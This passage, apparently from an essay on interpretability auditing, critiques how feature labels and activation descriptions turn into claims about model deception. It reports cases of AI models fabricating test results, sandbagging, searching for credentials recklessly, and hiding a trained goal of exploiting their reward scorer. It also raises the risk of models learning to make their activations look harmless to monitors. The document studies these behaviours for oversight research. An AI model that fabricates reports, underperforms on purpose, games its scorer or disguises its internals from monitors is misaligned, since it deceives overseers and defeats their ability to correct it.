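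Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives language models a larger role. A Claude-based investigator reads transcripts that monitoring has already flagged, along with descriptions of the activations, and looks for differences between the model's words and its internal state. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. One group, "Fabrication awareness", covers cases in which the model invents something and "internally knows" that it did.

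In the published example, the model reported that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had no tools for running code, so the report was false. The evidence that the model knew this comes from descriptions such as "never actually ran it in the session". These may be right, but the card's section on model internals doesn't report any steering, a comparison with random directions, or how often such descriptions appear when a model makes an honest mistake. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic doesn't treat any of the patterns as a sign of serious misalignment.

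### How a label becomes a claim

An imaginary audit with the Gemma features shows how a wrong or incomplete label could lead to a false assurance.

| Step | What people pass on | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | "Deception and betrayal" | The examples, the label's score and other labels that would fit |
| Keyword search | A list of features with "deception" in their labels | Features that track lies under other labels |
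| Chart or monitor | Activations below a cutoff | How many known lies the listed features catch |
| Written claim | "We found no internal signs of deception" | That the result covers only these features and this kind of lie |

Even if the label fits its examples, the search works and the chart shows the correct numbers, a reader of the final claim can't tell that the feature responds to stories about betrayal. An outsider without access to the model can't look up more examples.

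The keyword search is risky because a label can seem to match the researcher's question perfectly. *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging* uses a feature from Goodfire's Llama SAE labeled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". This seems ideal for studying sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. However, the experiment doesn't have to rely on the label, because the researchers prompted the model to sandbag and know what a successful intervention should restore. The prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering random features in the same way would show whether the label helped to find a better feature.

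Uncertainty can also disappear in a summary. Anthropic writes that neither the features nor the descriptions from Mythos Preview's search for credentials clearly show that the model knew its actions were wrong, and that they indicate only some awareness that the actions were unsafe or crossed a boundary. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes in summary that its analyses of reckless actions indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The evidence for the later model may be stronger, but "indicate" is the only sign of uncertainty in that sentence, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the evidence was a label, a description or a steering test.

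Retellings can change a result more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, says that Sonnet 4.5 takes the ethical path in order "to bypass the audit" and that steering reveals a "more realistic 8% misalignment rate". In the original experiment, the highest rate from any of the 14 steering directions was 8% to 9%, on one set of artificial scenarios, and most directions gave 5% or less. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and warned that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. The 8% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often the unsteered model would misbehave outside a test.

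A percentage can also be quoted without the rule used to calculate it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the activation descriptions, reports that the method shows the model registering that it is in an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark. The rule counts a transcript if at least one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the mentions were independent, 26% of transcripts would qualify even if only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test. The commentary does warn that repeated themes need independent validation before they become audit findings.

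All these errors could be honest ones, but a labeling model could also mislabel features on purpose.

### Labels as hypotheses

An unreliable label can still be useful if researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it in some other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The activation descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model used it, and even before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They searched the data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. If the descriptions had been wrong, the search would have wasted some time but wouldn't have produced a false finding.

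In another case, a programming tool returned 492, the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only once the model was giving its answer, so the researchers didn't conclude that it had planned to deceive. They then traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had computed 491 before using the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

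Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, while hidden instructions rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn this change into a steering direction, and applied that direction to one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. This supports the description's account of why the model had chosen even numbers.

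Such tests are easier when the correct answer is known in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide this goal. Agents given descriptions of the model's activations could identify the goal even without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. SAE features didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the goal that connected them.

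This approach works only as long as models don't learn to make their activations look harmless. Anthropic reports that it fixed some training problems the feature monitor revealed, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy whoever reads them.
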